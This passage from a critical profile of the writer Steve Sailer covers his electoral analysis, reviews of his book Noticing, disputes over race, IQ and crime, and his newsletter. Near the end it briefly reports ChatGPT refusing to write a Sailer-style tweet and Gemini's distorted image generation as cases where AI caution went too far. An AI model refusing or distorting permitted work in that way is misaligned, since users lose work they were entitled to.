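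In 2020 Trump gained among Hispanics but lost the election. His lead among white voters fell from 20 points to 17, and Joe Biden took back the same three states. That also supports Sailer's argument, since a small loss in a very large group outweighed a gain in a smaller one.

The 2024 result is much harder to fit. Trump's lead among white voters was the smallest of his three campaigns, yet he won the national vote for the first time. He gained 14 points among Hispanics, who cast a little over a tenth of the vote, which added about 1.6 points nationally. If Hispanics had voted as they did in 2020, and everyone else as they did in 2024, Kamala Harris would have won more votes than Trump. Surveys by the Pew Research Center, which checks its respondents against voting records, also show Trump's Hispanic support rising, from 28 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2024.

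White voters still supplied about four-fifths of Trump's votes in 2024. But Sailer had advised Republicans not to spend effort on minority voters because there was little to win, and that was wrong by 2024, if not before. His opponents in the party were also wrong to assume that Hispanics would reward a softer line on immigration, since Trump made his largest gains among them while promising mass deportations.

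### Prediction and influence

In December 2016 the conservative election analyst Michael Barone wrote in *National Review* that Sailer had charted Trump's path to victory back in 2001. This was generous praise from the magazine that had dropped Sailer in the 1990s, but it is not evidence that Trump or anyone who worked for him got the idea from Sailer.

Sailer has a few possible connections to Trump's campaign. Ann Coulter, who admires Sailer, published a book against immigration in 2015, and Trump praised it shortly before he announced his candidacy. That autumn Stephen Miller, later one of Trump's closest advisers, sent a link to VDARE to an editor at the right-wing site Breitbart, according to emails that the Southern Poverty Law Center published in 2019. These examples show that people close to Trump read the same outlets as Sailer's audience, but not that anyone adopted his electoral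 calculations.

Trump could also have found these ideas elsewhere, and a candidate who had never heard of Sailer could easily have run the same campaign. Trump was complaining about trade with Japan in the 1980s. Pat Buchanan ran for president in 1992 and 1996 against free trade and high immigration. After the 2012 election, the analyst Sean Trende pointed to the large number of white working-class voters who had stayed home.

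Sailer more plausibly had a looser influence, on what conservative writers thought and talked about. Michael Brendan Dougherty wrote in *The Week* in 2016 that Sailer seemed to have a "subliminal influence" on much of the right in the 2000s, even in places that would not publish him. Park MacDougald and Jason Willick took this up in their 2017 profile for *New York* magazine, "The Man Who Invented Identity Politics for the New Right". They thought respectable opinion had moved so far from what many Americans believed that there was a demand for writers who did not mind being denounced. They warned that if politics kept dividing by party and race, "Sailerism" might become an "uneasy center" between the identity politics of the left and open white nationalism. So far, the parties have instead become less divided by race, as Black, Asian and Hispanic voters shifted towards Trump between 2016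 and 2024, even though his rhetoric on immigration had hardly softened.

The essay on the profile in The American Conservative agreed that mainstream figures on the right read Sailer surreptitiously, and said he had not benefited because he refused to write for people who did not share his obsessions. The Critic's *Why this new book will pass unnoticed* (2024) also says that commentators and politicians read him secretly, and notes that Ross Douthat and David Brooks have named him in *New York Times* columns. Anyone can check those columns, but secret readers are harder to count, and most of the testimony about them comes from writers who like him. There is some reason for secrecy, since Andrews reports that a Florida university disciplined a professor for linking to one of Sailer's articles on a personal Twitter account.

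In Marginal Revolution's *What is neo-reaction?* (2016), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the "most significant neo-reaction thinker today probably is Steve Sailer". People often quote this line without its context. Neo-reaction usually means a group of online writers, of whom Curtis Yarvin is the best known, who want to replace democracy. That sense does not suit Sailer, who spent two decades advising a party on how to win elections. Cowen meant something broader, a "somewhat imagined collective doctrine" that he summarised in his own list of propositions about the decline of a ruling culture shaped by white men. He then criticised the doctrine, arguing that America had improved as white men's influence shrank, and said that neo-reaction was "very often racist".

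### Comments on other people's blogs

Cowen added that Sailer "often comments on this blog". Sailer has commented for many years on sites run by economists, liberal journalists and rationalists. The rationalists are the writers and readers around LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blogs who discuss reasoning, statistics and the risks of AI.

A few comments under his name remain on LessWrong. In one, Sailer objected to equating race with skin colour. He pointed out that the golfer Vijay Singh, a Fijian of Indian descent, is darker than the average African American, but no American considers him black. He argued that race is about ancestry, and that a racial group is an extended family that holds together better than most because it is partly inbred. The example works against equating race with skin colour, but his definition fits a village or a caste as well as a continent, so it does not determine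 how many races there are or where one ends. In another comment, he doubted that people would study rationality for its own sake and suggested selling it as a way to win arguments, make money or understand baseball statistics.

Some hosts replied to him in posts of their own. When a reader asked Cowen why Sailer was wrong, presumably about race and IQ, Cowen answered in Marginal Revolution's *Why Steve Sailer is wrong* (2009). He expected genetics to reveal more about individuals than about races. He also cited the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next, as a sign that environment matters and that everyone should be cautious. He wrote that Sailer was often very good at exposing hypocrisy about race, but that racism did far more harm, and he wished that anyone who specialised in attacking the hypocrisy would "ardently believe" that.

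The exchange with Bryan Caplan, an economist who supports open borders, was angrier. In 2014 Caplan asked readers of his blog at Econlib to consider a law that denied people with below-median incomes the right to have children. Sailer commented that England had worked in much the same way from 1200 to 1800, adding, "And we all know how badly that turned out!" He cited the economic historian Gregory Clark, who used wills to show that the rich had more surviving children.

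Caplan wrote a new post about those two sentences. He said they did not distinguish between a society where the rich happen to have more children and one that forbids the poor to have any, and implied that the second might be acceptable if the results were good. He conceded that Sailer had never endorsed such a law, but complained that readers should not have to wonder and that Sailer had "carefully cultivated" the uncertainty.

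Sailer replied that he was "a moderate who takes reasonable positions" and that Caplan was an extremist. He wrote that one could appreciate what one's ancestors had endured while "very much not wanting to inflict similar levels of competition upon our descendants". A reader then asked him to answer yes or no on whether he supported government policies to reduce births in some groups. In his next two comments, Sailer instead wrote about open borders, which he said would reduce the number of children Americans could have more than any law would.

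Other readers were divided. One called Sailer "the clearest example of dog-whistle blogging I've ever seen" and argued that he depended on donations from people more extreme than himself, whom he could neither offend nor openly join. Another challenged Caplan to quote Sailer recommending anything horrible even once. Caplan's evidence was thin, since it was a sarcastic remark about medieval England, not a proposal. But the reader's question was fair, and Sailer could easily have ended the argument by answering it.

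Sailer's dealings with Alexander are harder to document than those with Cowen and Caplan. Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote Slate Star Codex from 2013 to 2020 and then started Astral Codex Ten. The two men had similar views on the sudden rise in murders in the United States in 2020. Sailer blamed the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd on 25 May. He argued that police then stopped fewer drivers, especially black drivers, which led more people to carry illegal guns and drive recklessly.

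In 2022 Alexander reached a similar conclusion about the timing and defended it in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The 2020 Homicide Spike*, which does not mention Sailer. He replied to readers who blamed gun sales that Americans already owned about 400 million guns, and that the extra sales in 2020 increased the total by only about two percentage points more than in a normal year, while murders rose by 30 percent. He told those who blamed the pandemic that murders fell that year in the four Central American countries he checked. A doctoral student in criminology objected that researchers had found no link between cities' falling arrest rates and rising murder rates after the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri. Alexander accepted this as some evidence against him but thought that Baltimore, where arrests had fallen sharply, was hard to ignore. He thought the police might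 have withdrawn, as Sailer believed, or people might have stopped trusting them and taken revenge themselves, but he did not commit to either explanation.

Sailer's work on road deaths is useful here because revenge cannot explain car crashes. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, one reader recalled his chart showing black road deaths rising far above white ones after Floyd's death. Another cited government figures showing that, between 2018 and 2021, black deaths rose by 49 percent for homicide and 38 percent for crashes, Hispanic deaths by 40 and 30 percent, and white deaths by 12 and 10 percent. This pattern suggests that reduced traffic policing played a part. But the large Hispanic increase means that police cannot have pulled back only from black drivers, and speeding had already increased in March 2020, when the lockdowns emptied the streets.

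Sailer made the same case on Jabberwocking, the liberal journalist Kevin Drum's blog. One reader said the argument smelled racist but offered to change his mind if Sailer posted his sources. Another thought it was a perfectly reasonable hypothesis. A third remarked that Sailer had been turning up for years and had not changed.

He was still taking part in 2025, when Alexander wrote about the psychologist Richard Lynn's disputed estimates of national IQ. According to Amoeba_Girl, who posts on a forum that mocks rationalists, Sailer argued in the comments that believing in genetic differences between races is not in itself scientific racism. A reader replied that the truth of the belief was not the point.

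Rationalist bloggers let Sailer comment because they judge a comment by its argument and manners more than by its author. Alexander's rule at Slate Star Codex was that a comment should be at least two of true, kind and necessary. Sailer is usually polite and cites data, so he seldom gave a host an obvious reason to ban him. But Alexander at one point blocked the term "human biodiversity" from his comments, and readers got round the filter by writing "Horrible Banned Discourse".

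Sailer's comments show that he read these blogs, but they aren't evidence of what their hosts believed. A private email Alexander wrote in 2014, which its recipient published in 2021, is more direct evidence of his views. In it, he called human biodiversity "probably partially correct" and linked to a post on iSteve.

Critics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, say that such openness has made racist ideas look respectable. They also say that it drives away the people those ideas are about, who have little wish to debate their own intelligence with strangers, and that this makes the discussion less open than it appears. Cowen cited his own comments section as evidence that neo-reaction is often racist. A reader of Astral Codex Ten was worried about AI policy. The reader wrote that Alexander and many of his readers want governments to take the dangers of advanced AI seriously, and that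 it would be much harder to get the left to agree to any limits if the public came to see that concern as a right-wing cause.

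## Noticing, Substack and writing on AI, 2024 to 2026

Sailer's second book, *Noticing: An Essential Reader (1973–2023)*, came out in March 2024. Its publisher, Passage Publishing, is a small right-wing press founded by Jonathan Keeperman, a former university lecturer in California. The paperback has 458 pages and collects more than fifty articles. The dates in the subtitle begin in 1973, when Sailer was fourteen for most of the year, but the pieces that reviewers discuss date from 1996 onward.

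Bo Winegard, reviewing the book for the online magazine Aporia, notes that its sections have names such as "Sailer's Law of Mass Shootings". The book includes "Cousin Marriage Conundrum", an eleven-page "IQ FAQ" from 2007, a 1996 article on the baseball player Jackie Robinson, and essays on golf courses and old films. Murray, in the Claremont Review of Books, especially liked "What Will Happen in Afghanistan", which Sailer published two weeks after the attacks of September 2001. The piece moves from John Huston's film *The Man Who Would Be King* to the Kipling story behind it, then to Britain's defeats in Afghanistan, and finally to the prospects for an American invasion. Sailer admits that his columns often just stop, because he tends to "knock off around dawn".

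In the closing essay, "What If I'm Right?" (2022), Sailer explains that he works on the assumption that people's private observations and social scientists' measurements describe the same reality, so each can be checked against the other. Murray shares this philosophy, which The Federalist's *America’s Most Controversial Columnist Is Its Most Prophetic* (2024) likens to Aristotle's habit of starting from observed facts.

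Sailer had learned from testing commercials that everyday observation can show that a pattern exists but seldom shows why. This limits one of the book's arguments about race. Sailer says he has read hundreds of articles blaming racism for gaps in school test scores, yet black pupils don't outscore white ones in any of America's thousands of school districts. The gap is nearly universal, but its size varies enormously. Sean Reardon, a sociologist at Stanford, and his colleagues analysed about 200 million test results from 2009 to 2013 and found gaps ranging from almost zero to more than 1.2 standard deviations. The best predictors of a gap's size were the difference between black and white parents' incomes, the average education of local parents, and segregation. These correlations don't prove that racism causes the gap. But black families are also poorer than white ones in nearly every district,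 so finding the gap almost everywhere doesn't show whether its cause is genetic or environmental.

### Sailer's laws

Several of the ideas that reviewers like best are half jokes. According to Sailer's Law of Mass Shootings, a gunman who wounds more people than he kills is probably black, and one who kills more than he wounds is probably white. Richwine, in *Yes, I Read Steve Sailer*, a review for *Academic Questions*, thinks the rule is useful when the police are slow to release details. He says that extremists with rifles, who are typically white, kill a high share of the people they hit, whereas most shootings with many victims begin with a petty dispute in which someone fires a handgun into a crowd.

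Richwine is right that there are two kinds of shooting, but much of the rule's success is probably due to how common the second kind is. The *New York Times* counted 358 shootings in 2015 in which at least four people were killed or wounded. Nearly three-quarters of the victims and suspects whose race it could identify were black. Someone who guessed "black" every time, without looking at the casualty counts, would usually have been right.

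The rule does much worse on the famous cases, the ones most people are curious about. For example, it gets five well-known shootings wrong. In Las Vegas in 2017, a white gunman killed 60 people and wounded more than 400 with gunfire. White gunmen also wounded far more people than they killed at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012 and at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in 2022. Black gunmen killed many more people than they shot and wounded at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013 and in Virginia Beach in 2019.

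Sailer's Law of Female Journalism is harder to test. Sailer claims that the most heartfelt articles by women journalists tend to be demands for a change in society's values so that the writer herself will seem more attractive. Richwine connects this with research showing that men's and women's personalities differ more in countries with greater legal equality. That research may well be right, but it isn't evidence of why any journalist wrote an article. Nobody has counted the articles, and "heartfelt" is subjective, so a reader who enjoys the joke can choose the ones that fit.

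Murray, Richwine and the reviewers for The Federalist and The Critic all praise Sailer's record of predictions, and their best new example is "World War T". In this 2014 column for Taki's Magazine, he forecast that the next cultural campaign after gay marriage would concern transgender people. He was right and early, but not alone, since *Time* magazine put the actress Laverne Cox on its cover that same year with the headline "The Transgender Tipping Point".

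His explanation of the subject is more doubtful than his forecast. He relies on Ray Blanchard, the sex researcher from his old email group, who divided transgender women into two types: those attracted to men, who were usually very feminine as boys, and those aroused by the idea of themselves as women. Sailer illustrates the second type with women who had stereotypically masculine careers or tastes before they transitioned, such as the Olympic champion Caitlyn Jenner and the directors of *The Matrix*. Blanchard did find such arousal in many of his patients. Whether it causes the wish to change sex is disputed, and the physician Charles Moser reported in 2009 that many non-transgender women in a small sample described similar feelings. A stereotypically masculine taste, such as a liking for war films, is also weak evidence that someone belongs to the second type, since many other women share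 it.

Richwine also credits Sailer with explaining immigration under President Biden. Sailer's "Zeroth Amendment" is an imaginary addition to the Bill of Rights that forbids the president to enforce the border. He uses it to mock what he sees as a progressive assumption that foreigners have a right to move to America. Richwine, who works for a think tank that favours less immigration, notes that the foreign-born population grew from 45 million to 53.3 million during Biden's term. He argues that the steep fall in crossings under Trump shows that policy had caused much of the increase. That is a good argument about policy, but it doesn't establish that the motive was the one Sailer describes. Biden restricted asylum in June 2024, which a president who believed in the Zeroth Amendment would not have done, and crossings fell sharply before he left office.

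### The speaking tour

Sailer told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in June 2024 that between 2013 and 2023 it had been practically impossible to hear him give a speech anywhere. That changed with the book, which he toured the country to promote. In October he appeared before a sold-out audience in Washington with Jack Posobiec, a conservative commentator, and Amy Wax, a law professor whom the University of Pennsylvania had recently suspended for a year over her remarks on race. UnHerd (2024) described the audience as overwhelmingly male, mostly white and surprisingly young for a writer so fond of social science. Richwine recalled that people in Washington used to look around and whisper before admitting that they read Sailer, and he thought this taboo might be lifting.

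The most disputed invitation came from New College of Florida, a small public college in Sarasota. Governor Ron DeSantis had appointed conservative trustees in 2023 to remake the college. New College's *Socratic Stage* (2024) announced that Sailer would discuss crime on 8 October with Wilfred Reilly, a political scientist who generally prefers cultural explanations of racial gaps. The subject was whether crime rises in periods of intense activism because the police pull back, much as Sailer argued about 2020.

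*The Guardian* reported critically on the invitation in September. A columnist for FlaglerLive, a Florida news site, quoted the Hurricane Katrina column and placed Sailer on "the lunatic fringe of the lunatic fringe". As Hurricane Milton approached the coast, New College of Florida closed its campus from 7 to 11 October and cancelled that week's events, according to its *Hurricane Milton Update*. The discussion was postponed. The series resumed on 30 October with a debate about Stoicism. The college's archive of past events does not list the discussion among those held by mid-November.

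### The argument about race

Most reviews of *Noticing* appeared in conservative magazines, and several reviewers had a personal stake in its reception. Murray had belonged to Sailer's email group. Richwine left the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in 2013 after journalists reported that his doctoral dissertation had argued for selecting immigrants by IQ. Winegard calls himself a fan, and says that before a college fired him, one complaint against him was that he had liked a tweet by Sailer. These experiences help explain why so many of the reviewers discuss how Sailer has been treated, though they don't make the reviewers wrong.

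Murray made the most systematic defence. He checked more than 600 places where the book mentions black people or African Americans, and found some wisecracks but nothing close to a racial slur. He also quoted an essay from 2000 in which Sailer predicted equally large groups of black and Hispanic "jailbirds". In the next paragraph, Sailer wrote that America owes it to black citizens not to bring in immigrants to compete with them. Murray thought it typical of Sailer to put a jarring word next to a humane position.

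This is useful evidence of Sailer's manner and perhaps his motives, but weaker evidence of whether his claims are true. Murray also writes that Sailer discusses minorities as if they were just like anybody else. Winegard, who admires the book as much as Murray does, quotes a passage that is hard to reconcile with that description. In it, Sailer writes that African Americans "seem to have a particular tendency toward criminal violence". Sailer leaves open how much of this he attributes to nature and how much to nurture.

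In October 2023 he made a similar claim on the show of Charlie Kirk, founder of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, saying that Black Americans commit murder about ten times as often per person as white Americans and that poverty does not explain all of the difference. The ratio is about right for recent years if Hispanics are excluded from the white figure. Income alone does not account for the gap, but, as with test scores, other circumstances differ too. In a 2005 study of young people in Chicago, Robert Sampson and colleagues found that neighbourhood conditions, parents' marital status and how recently a family had immigrated together accounted for over 60 percent of the black–white gap in violence, while differences in IQ and impulsiveness accounted for very little. The study measured self-reported violence, most of it much less serious than murder, but it is a fair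 test of the idea that innate traits must explain whatever poverty does not.

Neither Kirk nor Carlson challenged Sailer, which is Ali Breland's main complaint in *The Far Right Is Becoming Obsessed With Race and IQ* (2024), an article for *The Atlantic*. Breland argues that what he calls race science had long existed on the fringe, and that popular hosts were now presenting it to millions as plain statistics. When Breland asked Sailer why he was more welcome than before, Sailer replied that society was "drifting back toward sanity".

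Breland asked Sailer for his reasoning and tried to answer it, so Chronicles' *The Crime of Noticing* is not quite fair in objecting that he attacked Sailer's character and ignored his arguments. Sailer told Breland he saw no strong reason to think intelligence very different from height, which depends on both genes and environment. He argued that good nutrition cannot explain why people are tall in some poor parts of Serbia and South Sudan. Breland replied that the genetic variants linked to intelligence so far predict only a small part of a person's IQ score.

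Breland's reply is weak because undiscovered variants may also matter, but the comparison with height offers a better one. North and South Korea resemble Lewontin's two plots of seed, because their people have the same ancestry but South Koreans are now several centimetres taller on average. Genetic evidence about groups is also easy to misread. Researchers once thought they had found strong evidence that natural selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. In 2019 two teams showed that much of this evidence came from a failure to separate the effects of genes from other differences between the regions. Height is far easier to measure than intelligence, and geneticists understand it much better. Sailer may be right that genes help make some populations tall, but we can't estimate from that how much genes contribute to a gap in IQ.

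The Critic's reviewer took a middle position. He cited the psychologist Richard Nisbett and James Flynn, who both argued for environmental explanations, but thought that a factual belief should not make a writer untouchable. As evidence that hereditarianism has academic support, he said that "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a 1994 statement by 52 academics, backed the conclusions of *The Bell Curve*. The signatories defended IQ tests and the existence of average differences between groups, but wrote that there was no definitive answer on what causes those differences. The reviewer was also uneasy about the company Sailer kept, and noted that an outlet that regularly published Sailer had just run an article calling it a moral imperative to be "anti-Jewish". He did not suggest that Sailer agreed with it, but thought that writing alongside such people made others' suspicions easier to understand.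 He also thought that shutting Sailer out of respectable magazines had left him few other places to publish.

The year before the book appeared, the political writer Michael Lind made a fuller case against Sailer's ideas in *Against the Eugenicons*, published in Compact. He argued that hereditarians compare categories that mean little biologically. "Hispanic", for example, covers both a Maya from Yucatán and an Argentine whose ancestors were all Italian. Lind offered culture and class as better explanations. He cited Thomas Sowell, a conservative economist who traced violence in northern black neighbourhoods to a culture of honour that black and white Southerners had shared, and William Julius Wilson, a sociologist who blamed the loss of factory jobs. When jobs later disappeared from white towns in the Midwest, deaths from drugs, drink and suicide rose there too, and no one attributes that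 rise to a change in the residents' genes.

That example shows how quickly circumstances can change a group's fortunes. It can't rule out a genetic contribution to lasting differences, and the measured gaps between groups still exist even if the categories are vague. Lind's stronger point is that hereditarians often write as if the only alternative to their view were to blame everything on present-day racism. He also describes them as a movement that wants low taxes, fewer births among the poor and less democracy, but this fits Sailer less well. Sailer has spent much of his career arguing for policies he thinks would raise the wages of less educated Americans. In *Noticing* he also lists malnutrition, disease and poor schooling among the things that keep people from reaching their genetic potential.

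### The newsletter

Sailer's Substack account dates from about 2022, and in 2024 it replaced iSteve at the Unz Review as his main outlet. VDARE's suspension that year ended his much older connection with that site. Sailer had previously asked his readers for donations. Substack lets a writer reserve some posts for paying subscribers, and it keeps 10 percent of the subscription income. A writer with 2,000 subscribers paying $5 a month would receive about $108,000 a year before card fees.

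In 2026 the newsletter directory Reletter counted 1,201 issues of Sailer's newsletter and "thousands" of paid subscribers. It ranked the newsletter thirtieth among Substack's paid culture publications but only 250th among the free ones, which suggests a fairly small readership that is unusually willing to pay. The subjects are as mixed as they were on the blog. Five consecutive posts that year dealt with what makes someone European, a writer who had worked for both Carlson and Kirk, artificial intelligence, baseball batting averages, and how conspiracy theories on the right differ from those in the mainstream. All five were for paying subscribers, and each drew a few dozen comments, while several hundred were common at the Unz Review.

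### Artificial intelligence

AI is a minor subject in Sailer's work. His best-known connection with it is ChatGPT's refusal to write a Steve Sailer tweet, which Helen Andrews reported at the start of a 2023 article in Compact. ChatGPT replied that his tweets were often "controversial and divisive" and that writing one would go against OpenAI's values.

Chatbots vary their answers, so another user might have got the tweet that same day. The refusal shows how cautious ChatGPT could be in early 2023, but not how later models would behave. Companies were then trying to stop their systems from producing offensive material, and sometimes they went too far. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from making images of people. Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) describes how Gemini had drawn popes, Vikings and German soldiers of the Second World War as black, and often as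 women. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense.

Sailer wrote about AI policy himself in a 2026 newsletter post, "A.I.: 'Solution Unsatisfactory?'". He recommended a short story that Robert Heinlein wrote in December 1940, more than four years before the first atomic bomb, to anyone trying to think through the possible effects of AI.

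In "Solution Unsatisfactory", the United States develops a radioactive dust that can kill everyone in a city, and Britain uses it to force Germany's surrender. Colonel Clyde Manning, who runs the project, sees that other countries will soon be able to make the dust and that there is no defence against it. America therefore demands that every other country disarm. After a brief war with a rival that has also made the dust, Manning sets up an international patrol to control it. When a new president tries to use the patrol for his own ends, Manning seizes power and becomes dictator of the world. Heinlein called the story "Foreign Policy", but his editor, John W. Campbell, gave it the title that Sailer borrowed.

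The story fits AI in some ways. Other countries can learn to build a powerful system once one has done so, and each has a reason to hurry if it expects the others to. But the dust is useful only as a weapon, and a government can lock it in a depot. Companies sell AI to the public for ordinary work, which makes it much harder to confine or ban. The history of real atomic weapons is also less bleak than Heinlein expected. The American monopoly lasted only until 1949, no one became dictator of the world, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although there were some very close calls. AI policy still faces Manning's problem, because any government or company trusted to keep the most dangerous systems away from other people would have enormous power over those people.
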